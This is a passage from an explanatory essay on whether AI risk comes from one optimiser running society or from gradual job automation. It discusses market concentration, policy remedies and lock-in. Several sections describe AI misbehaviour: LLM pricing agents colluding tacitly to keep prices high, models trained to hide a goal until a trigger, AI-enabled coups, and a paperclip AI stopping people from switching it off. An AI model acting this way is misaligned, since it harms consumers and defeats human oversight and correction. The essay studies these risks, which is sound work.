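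Critics, several of whom Hanson quotes, replied that people will join services into agents because agents are more useful. Peter McCluskey considered the task of curing cancer, which Drexler would have people break into narrower goals and check one by one. McCluskey thought the checking might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with letting one agent do the whole task, and he found the example "close enough to be unsettling". Rohin Shah pointed to the record of deep learning, where a system trained on a whole task tends to beat one that engineers assemble from parts. He expected services to come first and a unified agent to outperform them later. Another critic thought that if many services needed the same abilities, merging them would use fewer resources.

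Hanson is unconvinced, because people once made a similar prediction about companies. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one main monopolist, and those monopolists to merge. Most scholars today don't expect that even of unregulated firms. A firm gains by doing work itself when the work needs close coordination or is hard to write into a contract. Otherwise, buying from someone else is usually cheaper.

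But some of the limits on firms may come from their reliance on people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that people communicate slowly and may shirk, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers can try to train them not to shirk. This adds to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's reasons for expecting larger firms. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model, which Koh built with two colleagues, in which the cost of running unrelated businesses within one firm gradually falls. At some point the economy abruptly shifts from many specialised firms to a few that operate in a wide range of industries.

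So far each side has been partly right. The critics were right about the technology, since one general model can now translate, write code and answer customers. Agents also account for 80% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach hundreds of models, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Drexler was right about how companies use these models, because companies mostly give agents bounded jobs, as with the business agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued. A general model with a narrow job is still far from being a planner, but it is easier to turn into one than Drexler's translation service would have been, because it already has many of the abilities a planner needs.

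### A few models under most deployments

Many deployments might come to resemble one system simply because they run on the same model. How close the market is to this depends on what is counted. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's share of company spending on direct access to models at 55%, with OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. Another investor, a16z, surveyed 100 large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%, in results published around the start of 2026. Each firm found that a company it had invested in was ahead. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and The Decoder notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI. The surveys also covered different companies at different times, and the market may have changed in between.

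Two other sources count customers instead of money. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from US businesses that use Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports which platform 162 firms mainly use to build and run agents.

| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
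|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Spending on direct access to models | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| a16z, around the start of 2026 | Spending on models by 100 large companies | Well below OpenAI | About 56% | Well below OpenAI |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Businesses that pay each supplier | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not reported |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Main platform for agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |

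The sources differ on who leads, but all of them show a small group far ahead of the rest. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. On Menlo's figures, the three largest suppliers alone contributed 2,770 points last year and 4,067 this year. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated.

Customers are less tied to one supplier than this suggests. Of the businesses in Kharazian's data, 56.8% pay for AI. Since 44.8% pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, at least 28.6% must pay both, about half of those that pay for AI. New suppliers can also grow quickly. The share paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month. In Menlo's figures, open models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage, so spending shares overstate how much of the work depends on the largest companies.

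Even a complete monopoly would not give every copy of a model the same aim, since an insurer's copy settles claims and a dairy's copy orders milk. However, Bostrom allowed for a singleton without a ruler, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals count as one agency because they have come to accept basically the same values. Copies of one model learn many of the same habits in training, so they may refuse the same requests, or favour the same suppliers when nobody has told them which to use.

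Hadfield and Koh explain how such habits could distort a market. Unrelated mistakes by AI agents that buy things for people roughly cancel out, but if all the agents lean towards the same marketplace, their mistakes don't cancel out and prices stop reflecting what people want. Copies may also fail together, as in the correlated failures described earlier. Hadfield and Koh argue from general principles and do not measure how often this happens.

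For now, the company that supplies the copies has a clearer central influence than the copies themselves. It can change how all of them behave at once with a single update, and most of its customers could not say exactly what had changed. This concentrates control in the company, but the company would become something like a single optimiser only if it used its updates to steer customers towards its own aim. Customers who noticed could switch to another supplier.

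### Cooperation without an agreement

The two insurers' agents could also start acting as one without anyone directing them. So far they have set prices only once. If they set them every month, each has to account for what the other will do next, and they may arrive at *tacit collusion*, in which rivals keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

Let δ be how much an agent values next month's profit compared with this month's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treat the profits in the table as monthly instead of yearly. Suppose each agent keeps its price high until the other cuts, then cuts its own for good. Staying high earns 10 every month, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. Cutting earns 14 once and 6 a month afterwards, which is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Staying high is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more, so two agents can keep the prices a single owner would choose if both are at least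 that patient.

Language models behave roughly this way in experiments. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes tests by Fish and colleagues in which agents reached prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Each agent tended to raise or lower its price after its competitor did. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's written reasoning and let the test continue, prices came out higher, which suggests that this reasoning was part of the cause.

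*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines what disrupts price collusion between AI agents. Pairs of equally patient agents kept prices high. Most differences between the agents weakened this effect, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one could follow it. A plain instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production and below what ordinary competition would have produced.

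This is good news for regulators, and it supports Drexler's claim that collusion among AI systems is easy to disrupt. Fish and colleagues found that small changes to the instructions could substantially change how far prices rose. But an insurer that profits from high prices has little reason to add a sentence that lowers them.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, though it concerns older and simpler software. Hadfield and Koh cite Stephanie Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

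Software may also have ways to cooperate that people lack. Hadfield and Koh mention a result by Moshe Tennenholtz about programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each of two insurers can submit a program that keeps its price high if the rival program is identical and cuts it otherwise. If one insurer submits this program, the other earns 10 by submitting it too and at most 6 by submitting anything else, so both prices stay high even if the firms compete only once. Two copies of the same language model can't read each other this way, but each might correctly predict the other's reasoning.

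Still, collusion of this kind makes many systems act as one only on a single matter, such as price. The insurers' customers pay too much, but the collusion doesn't extend to planning the town they live in. In Andon Labs' vending tests, the agents' attempt to fix prices soon broke down.

### Skills that add up

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means one AI system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that AGI may first appear as a *patchwork*, a network of agents that together can do what none of them can do alone.

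Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third pulls the figures out of the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first combines the results. To illustrate how much this can help, suppose the report has four steps, and each agent gets its own speciality right 95% of the time but any other step only 40% of the time. An agent working alone would produce a correct report about 6% of the time (0.95 × 0.4³), while the four together would do so about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). But errors build up in longer chains, and with 20 such steps the figure falls to 36% unless somebody checks the work along the way.

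Tomašev and colleagues think markets will favour this arrangement because the best models are too expensive for most tasks. Businesses would buy cheaper specialist models and software to assign them work. Common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another make this easier. The patchwork could grow slowly as agents gain skills, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinating program. It could also include people hired for narrow jobs, such as lifting boxes, while the network sets the objectives.

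Such a network might become generally capable without anyone noticing, because no company would have a single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems their members can't solve alone, across many fields, and for clusters of agents that keep working together. Both are sensible signs to look for, but somebody would need records from many companies to see them.

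Part of the argument is now dated. It rested on single agents being patchy and unable to complete long tasks, and the evidence included a limit of under three hours for most models on software work. By July 2026 Epoch AI was letting models work alone for weeks on rebuilding real programs, and the best of them scored 56%. Spending doesn't clearly favour cheap specialists yet either. The most expensive models took 69.5% of the AI spending that Kharazian tracked in October, slightly more than the month before. Their share of tasks would be lower, and he expects cheaper models to gain as AI spreads beyond engineering. But if one model can do all four steps of the financial report, fewer people will need a patchwork.

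A patchwork of AI systems also doesn't need a common aim. In the report example it has one, because the first agent hands out the work to finish the report. But agents in a market could coordinate through prices without wanting the same thing, as the people who mine tin and the people who use it do in Hayek's example. A network could therefore be capable of everything a national planner does without anyone using it to plan. It would act as one only after somebody gave the coordinating agent a broad objective and the rest accepted its orders.

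A network of AI systems can be hard to control even if it has no aim. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They compare this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading is thought to have helped wipe about $1 trillion off US share values within minutes, though most of that value soon returned. None of the trading programs was designed to cause a crash, but for a few minutes they all sold as if they were coordinated.

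The same work notes that in early studies of bargaining, more capable AI assistants got better deals for their users. If everyone bargains through an assistant thousands of times a day, small advantages could add up. If a rich household spends $80,000 a year and its assistant gets prices 1% lower than a poor household's assistant would, it saves an extra $800 a year, probably more than enough to pay for the better assistant. Such advantages would concentrate wealth without producing a planner, though the people who gained would be better placed to use the next route.

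### Many systems under one command

Many AI systems could also act as one without sharing a model, colluding or combining their skills. They would only have to obey the same person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three ways in which a very small group could use AI to take over a state:

- A head of state or company replaces staff with AI that is openly loyal to that one person.
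- Someone builds hidden loyalties into AI that others then install in the army or government.
- A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for weapons, hacking or political strategy.

If AI replaced soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer depend on their cooperation. Each system could still do a narrow job, such as flying a drone, reading intercepted letters or paying pensions. Together they would carry out one person's plan, so the country would have something close to a single optimiser with a human at its centre. Drexler's AI services offer no protection against this, as he recognised. He thought his approach made the question of AI's own choices more manageable and drew attention to what people might choose to do with AI.

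Nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup of this kind, and the evidence for this route is mostly indirect. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a signal appears, which shows that a secret loyalty is technically possible. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. But Forethought assumes AI far more capable than the models of early 2025, and two of the three dangers require armies or governments to hand over important work to AI.

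Having several AI companies helps less against a president attempting a coup than against a runaway project. Forethought considers the danger much greater if only one project leads, but still serious with several, because a president could buy from all of them and demand obedience from each. It proposes, among other remedies, buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and forbidding any one person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. By Menlo's figures, three companies receive 95% of the spending, which leaves a government little choice of independent suppliers.

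Obedience to one person seems the most likely way for many narrow deployments to become something like a single AI running society. A shared model, collusion or combined skills would not explain where an aim for the whole society would come from. A person whom the systems obey already has such an aim, and can use systems that a country installed years earlier for ordinary reasons, such as saving money on clerks.

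### Why someone might want a single authority

Bostrom also gives reasons for wanting a singleton, provided it is a good one. It could stop arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war. It could prevent one state or elite from using a new technology to dominate everyone else. It could also keep competition from slowly removing things people value, a loss close to the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

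An example with two kinds of company run by AI illustrates the argument about competition. Both earn 20% a year on their capital. The generous companies pay half of that to people, as wages, taxes or dividends, and reinvest the rest, so they grow by 10% a year. The ruthless ones reinvest everything and grow by 20%. If the ruthless companies start with 1% of all capital, they have half of it after about 53 years and 99% after about 106. This can happen without anyone choosing it, and every manager of a generous company could be decent.

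Hadfield and Koh describe a harsher version by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In their model, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. A fault makes some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell which ones have it. The faulty machines take over, and in every stable outcome human consumption falls to zero. A real economy would have inspectors, and owners who expect to benefit from what they pay for. But the model shows that ordinary market prices don't necessarily prevent this outcome.

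A government could stop the ruthless companies without a singleton, by taxing what they reinvest. This becomes harder when the companies move to a country without the tax, or when that country's army benefits from their growth. Each government then has a reason to keep its own tax low, even if all of them would prefer a high tax everywhere. Bostrom claims that only an authority above all governments can reliably solve this kind of problem.

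Treaties sometimes solve this problem too. Nearly 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large multinational companies, though the arrangement has been shaky since the US withdrew its support in 2025. The generous companies in the example also keep growing. By the time their share has fallen to half of all capital, they are about 156 times as large as at the start and pay people about 156 times as much. That leaves time to negotiate, unless the ruthless companies use their growing share to prevent it.

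Bostrom acknowledges the risk of a bad singleton. A badly run state today may lose people to emigration, fall behind its neighbours, be invaded or copy better ideas from other states, but a singleton would have no neighbours, so none of this could happen to it. He also warns that trying to create one by force could be dangerous in itself, because powerful states would resist.

He suggests that a singleton could be much less intrusive than a world government. A superintelligent machine might enforce only a few rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. People and companies would go on pursuing their own aims, and nobody would centrally plan the dairy's deliveries. Both pictures would then be partly true, with one system enforcing the rules and many narrow deployments operating under them.

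This is the most attractive version of the idea, but how little the machine interfered would depend on its objective or on the people who controlled it. To enforce even one rule against every army on Earth, it would need to be stronger than all of them. An authority that powerful could add a second rule at any time, and nobody could refuse.

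## How the two dangers differ in severity, speed and chance of recovery

A machine strong enough to overrule every army could ruin a society within days if its objective were wrong. Ten thousand AI claims agents would more likely do their damage over decades, which leaves time to repair some of it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses this contrast to define two kinds of *existential risk*, the possibility that humanity dies out or declines so far that it can never recover. The risk is *decisive* if it would come from one abrupt, large-scale event, and *accumulative* if many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some trigger caused a permanent collapse.

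### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The usual example of a decisive risk is Bostrom's thought experiment about an extremely capable AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, factories and energy because they help it do this, and each gain makes the next one easier. It also stops people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips.

Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies have resisted the taxes that would fund a basic income. Fake videos have made people distrust the news, and governments watch almost everyone. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy at home to help each other.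 Regional conflicts grow into wars.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system | Many systems, each doing local damage |
| How it spreads | Through nearly all of society at once | Through some sectors, which then affect others |
| How it develops | Quickly and in one direction | Slowly, with partial recoveries, until a trigger |

A single optimiser belongs mainly in the first column, but only if its objective is badly wrong and nobody can correct it. It could also damage a country slowly, for example by closing one dairy a year, much as Soviet planning damaged the Soviet economy over decades.

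Job automation belongs in the second column, though it fits the definition imperfectly because a town with fewer jobs and less tax revenue is worse off but hasn't collapsed. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, lost jobs matter mainly because they leave people poorer and angrier when the power goes out.

An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic spread worldwide within months and killed millions, but world output fell by only about 3% in 2020 and more than recovered in 2021, partly because the same connections carried vaccines. The scenario is a believable account of how separate harms could make one another worse, but it gives much less reason to think the resulting crisis would be permanent.

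*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step in a scenario where AI eliminates humanity needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that recovery would fail.

### A hundred systems with one fault

A slow build-up of separate systems can still end in a sudden failure if the systems share a weakness. Suppose 100 insurers each have a claims system with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, one system fails each day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more systems fail on the same day is

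P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00000008

where the sum runs from k = 10 to 100. That is about one day in 13 million, or once in 36,000 years. Now suppose all 100 systems run on the same model, and every failure comes from a fault in that model. They all fail together on one day in a hundred, which is three or four times a year.

| | Independent systems | Systems with one shared fault |
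|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Days with ten or more failures | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

A regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference. The shared model might even seem safer, because it has a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day month without a failure, while the independent systems would have about 30 failures in total.

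Most real cases lie between these two, but even a little sharing makes it much more likely that all the systems fail together. If only one failure in a hundred comes from the shared fault, all 100 systems still fail at once about every 27 years. When two insurers are down, their customers wait a day and other firms can help, but when all 100 are down, nobody can help, and the clerks who once settled claims by hand may have retired.

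Shared faults can also be harder to notice. If one insurer's system undervalues flood damage, an auditor can see that its payments are lower than everyone else's. If all the insurers use the same flawed model, their figures agree, and the auditor may take this as a sign that the figures are right.

A single optimiser that did all 100 jobs would be in the same position as the systems with a shared fault. For its total failure to be as rare as ten simultaneous failures among the independent systems, it would have to be about 130,000 times as reliable as each of them. Its failure could also be worse, because it could move money, fuel and police in support of its mistake, while faulty copies of a claims model would all make the same mistake only about claims.

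However, separate systems are not always safer. A widely used model gets more testing, and its developer can repair a fault for everyone at once. If the 100 insurers built their own systems badly, so that each failed on 5% of days, ten or more would be down on about 2.8% of days, which is more often than the shared model fails. All 100 would practically never fail at once.

### Mistakes that last

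The severity of a failure also depends on how long it lasts. War destroyed much of Japan's economy in the 1940s, but output passed its pre-war level in the 1950s. A smaller mistake can do more harm if nobody can undo it. *Lock-in* means that an arrangement of power or values has become so stable that later generations cannot change it.

Suppose a bad arrangement costs h points of welfare a year, and people have a chance p of ending it in any given year. It lasts 1/p years on average, so its expected total cost is

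h / p

A disastrous policy that does 20 points of harm a year, with a 25% chance of ending each year, does 80 points of harm in total on average. A mildly bad policy that does 2 points of harm a year, with a 0.5% chance of ending each year, does 400. The total grows without limit as the yearly chance of ending approaches zero.

This comparison treats a loss in 150 years as equal to the same loss today. Economists often give later years less weight, and a discount of 3% a year is enough to make the disastrous policy the worse of the two. The importance of lock-in therefore depends partly on how much weight future generations should get.

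A single AI running society could make the chance of recovery very small. Dictators die, and their successors often change course, as the Soviet leadership did after Stalin's death in 1953. But an AI planner could copy itself unchanged for centuries. Good intentions would not remove the danger, because a planner that had faithfully enforced the views of most governments in 1750 would have preserved slavery.

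Many narrow deployments could also become hard to reverse, though for more ordinary reasons. If a tenth of the insurer's remaining experienced clerks retire each year and nobody replaces them, about a third are left after ten years and an eighth after twenty. The insurer could still train new clerks, and a town that had lost its clerks could copy one that had kept them. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to AI does not by itself make people permanently powerless, as long as they keep real decision rights, workable replacements and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In gradual disempowerment, people would lose these safeguards too.

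A single AI running society is the more severe danger, mainly because a bad one could remove every means of recovery at once. When many jobs are automated, the chance of recovery is better at first but may shrink each year without anyone noticing.

### Whether institutions have time to adapt

If damage builds up slowly enough, schools, courts and governments can respond before it becomes permanent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting this. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose large effects took decades to arrive.

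*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods from the development of products, and both from adoption. In slides on the paper, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. People then begin making simple apps with it, and eventually they may change what they expect software to do. Each stage has its own speed limit. An insurer can buy an AI agent to handle claims in an afternoon, but it may need years to reorganise its departments and settle who is liable for mistakes.

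Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can be slow to take up a technology after its release. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. The share of US doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

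These figures are old and models have improved enormously since, but that alone does not refute the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI advances quickly. The employment data so far mostly support them. The hiring gap for young people in exposed jobs took more than three years to open, and overall US unemployment is still low. Software may be the best test, since AI has advanced especially fast there. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

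The argument is much weaker for a single AI that gets far ahead. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for hospitals to rewrite their rules or for insurers to retrain staff. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI is already greatly speeding up AI research, citing as evidence an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic.

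The two men had partly conceded this point in their guide, writing that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless something like that makes the past a poor guide to the future. He still expects obstacles outside the laboratory to limit what such systems could do, but he thinks humans could lose control if the process ran with no people involved.

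Slow adoption doesn't guarantee successful adaptation either. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the last century despite its obvious drawbacks. An institution that takes 50 years to adopt a useful machine may take as long to deal with a harmful one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, adds that effects may be gradual only at first.

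Slow adoption gives institutions some time to deal with job losses but offers little protection against a sudden takeover that begins inside an AI company.

### What the forecasts are about

Experts disagree about how soon such a takeover could happen, and news reports often mix up forecasts of different events. Paul Christiano, who had described a slow loss of influence in 2019, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. In Toronto that November, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and not even the US president could stop them.

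Later that month, in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about a different event, the arrival of AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to automate AI research soon and then speed it up greatly. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software could bring perhaps ten years of progress in six months without many more chips and much more data.

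| Who | Event | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Within three years | "something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, unless the industry slows down | Within a year | Perhaps one in three |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
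| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

The one-year estimates come from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), which notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. They fit the three-year figure better than they may seem to. A steady 10% annual risk would add up to only 27% over three years, but Christiano said much of the risk lay further ahead, and his coin-flip estimate assumes that nobody slows down.

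A takeover also differs from extinction. Christiano thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but he regards it as the end of human self-government even if they survive. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

AI could surpass every expert and still follow instructions, so Erdil's 20% is not a risk of takeover. Patel says Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between them was not huge, and that even the lower figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

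These are judgments by well-informed people, with no record of earlier takeovers to check them against. Christiano's warning deserves attention partly because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. If he is right, a takeover could come before AI has changed most jobs. If Erdil's middle estimate is right, job automation will take another 14 years to complete, and its slower harms will probably come before any takeover.

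Not all experts rank a takeover as their greatest concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas, out of 24, where they were most concerned about AI causing harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each area, so even the leading concerns were far from a consensus. In an earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the biggest misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slow harms that accumulate.

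### Whether talk of extinction distracts from job loss

Some critics think these forecasts are harmful because a public worried about extinction may forget about workers, such as claims clerks, whose jobs are being automated. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of this argument into two steps. Talk of extinction must increase hype and investment in AI, and the hype must then draw attention away from present harms. The first step is uncertain because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and the second is uncertain because people can invest in a technology while still objecting to what it does.

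Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

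The items about extinction raised participants' rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, and job losses were among their main worries.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such difference, so the second result may have been due to chance.

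Warnings about near harms may also be better at getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They report that concern rises when messages deal with closer harms such as losing work, which they checked in a test on 1,063 people.

However, reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years, and the complaint is not only about individuals' concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how extinction warnings affect research funding and regulators' attention. People can worry about two things at once, but a ministry with ten AI specialists has to divide them between work on takeovers and work on jobs.

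## What law and public policy can do about each

A ministry with ten AI specialists should send them where they can achieve most, which depends on governability as well as severity. Four tests make governability easier to judge:

1. Can people notice the harm while it is still small?
2. Can somebody stop it?
3. Can a court or the voters hold someone responsible?
4. Can people undo the damage?

Governments have dealt with lost jobs for over a century, so there is good evidence on how well the usual remedies work. But nobody has governed a single AI that runs a society, and the closest evidence comes from much simpler systems.

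### Remedies for lost jobs

Statistics record job losses but not the jobs that employers never advertise. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who give notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a reason. The town's insurer would never have to answer, because it dismissed nobody. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would also make large employers report jobs they left unfilled because of AI. That would help, although a manager may not know whether a job went unfilled because of AI or because of a slow year.

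Unemployment insurance has a similar gap. A graduate who never got a first job usually can't claim it, and the payroll data suggest that young people looking for their first jobs are losing the most. For people who have lost a job, the insurance works well at first. The economist Jonathan Gruber estimated that American households cut their food spending by about 7% when the main earner became unemployed, and would have cut it by 22% without the insurance. In most US states the payments stop after 26 weeks, and Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel found that spending then drops by another 12%.

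The evidence on retraining is mixed. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people. On average, the programmes did little for employment in the first year but more after two or three years, especially if they taught skills.

Results can also depend on how researchers choose the comparison group. Trade Adjustment Assistance was a US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. An evaluation for the US government found that participants were earning less after four years than similar workers who had not taken part. Benjamin Hyman instead compared applicants whose cases went to officials with different approval rates, so luck partly decided who got help. He found that the programme raised workers' total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded to almost nothing by the tenth. His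 method is more convincing, because people who sign up for retraining may have worse prospects to begin with.

Retraining works best when it prepares people for particular jobs that local employers are trying to fill. In randomised trials reviewed by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, several programmes of this kind raised earnings by more than a tenth, and the best by about a third. But these programmes screen applicants carefully, which a government could not do if it had to retrain everyone. Some also prepare people for computer work, where AI is advancing fastest. If a course costs a clerk $20,000 in fees and lost pay and raises earnings by $5,000 a year, the clerk needs four years to recover the money, and would lose some of it if AI could do the same work after three.

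*Wage insurance* pays part of the difference when somebody takes a worse-paid job, so nobody has to guess which skills will last. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over, covering half the difference up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit, and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total. The scheme roughly paid for itself. But the displaced clerk who lost $125,000 over ten years would get only $10,000 back. Congress let all of Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse for new applicants in 2022.

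Governments could also give people money. In a trial that ended in 2023, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The first group worked a little over an hour less each week and earned about $1,500 a year less than the second, not counting the payments. That loss is modest compared with the $12,000 a year they received. But the trial can't show what would happen to prices, wages or taxes if everybody got the money.

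Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government now spends. A *public wealth fund*, which invests on behalf of citizens, could cover this without new taxes, but at a 3% return it would need about $106 trillion, more than the value of all the companies on the US stock market. Even a payment of $1,000 a year would require $9 trillion. Norway's fund, the largest of its kind, has roughly $2 trillion for fewer than six million people. A fund is still worth starting early, because if AI shifts income from wages to capital, the fund will grow when people need it.

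Taxes affect how much firms automate. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the US taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. Suppose a clerk can do a piece of work for $100 before tax and AI can do it for $110. At those rates, the clerk costs $125 and the AI $115.50, so a firm automates the work even though the AI uses more resources. Equal tax rates would prevent this, but they would not protect the clerk's job if AI could do the work for $20.

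Competition law can stop a dominant AI supplier from tying customers to its products or otherwise abusing its position. It does little to slow automation, and may speed it up. An insurer that keeps clerks it could replace is at a disadvantage against rivals that automate, and if all the insurers agreed to keep their clerks, they might be breaking the law. A government can bind every firm at once with a tax or a rule, but only within its own borders.

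Automation does very badly on the third test. A young person cannot sue over a job that nobody advertised, and every employer in the town acted legally. Voters can punish a government for doing nothing if they agree that something has gone wrong. Money can replace lost income quite well, but not ten years of missed work experience.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was closer to a single system running a country because it applied one automated rule nationwide, though it had a narrow purpose and needed no AI. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services used it to find people who had received too much in benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), it covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

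Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for what they earned in a year. The department wrongly divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the income for every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and received A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. The student's average income is A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the student seems to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The department would demand A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in total, even though the student owed nothing.

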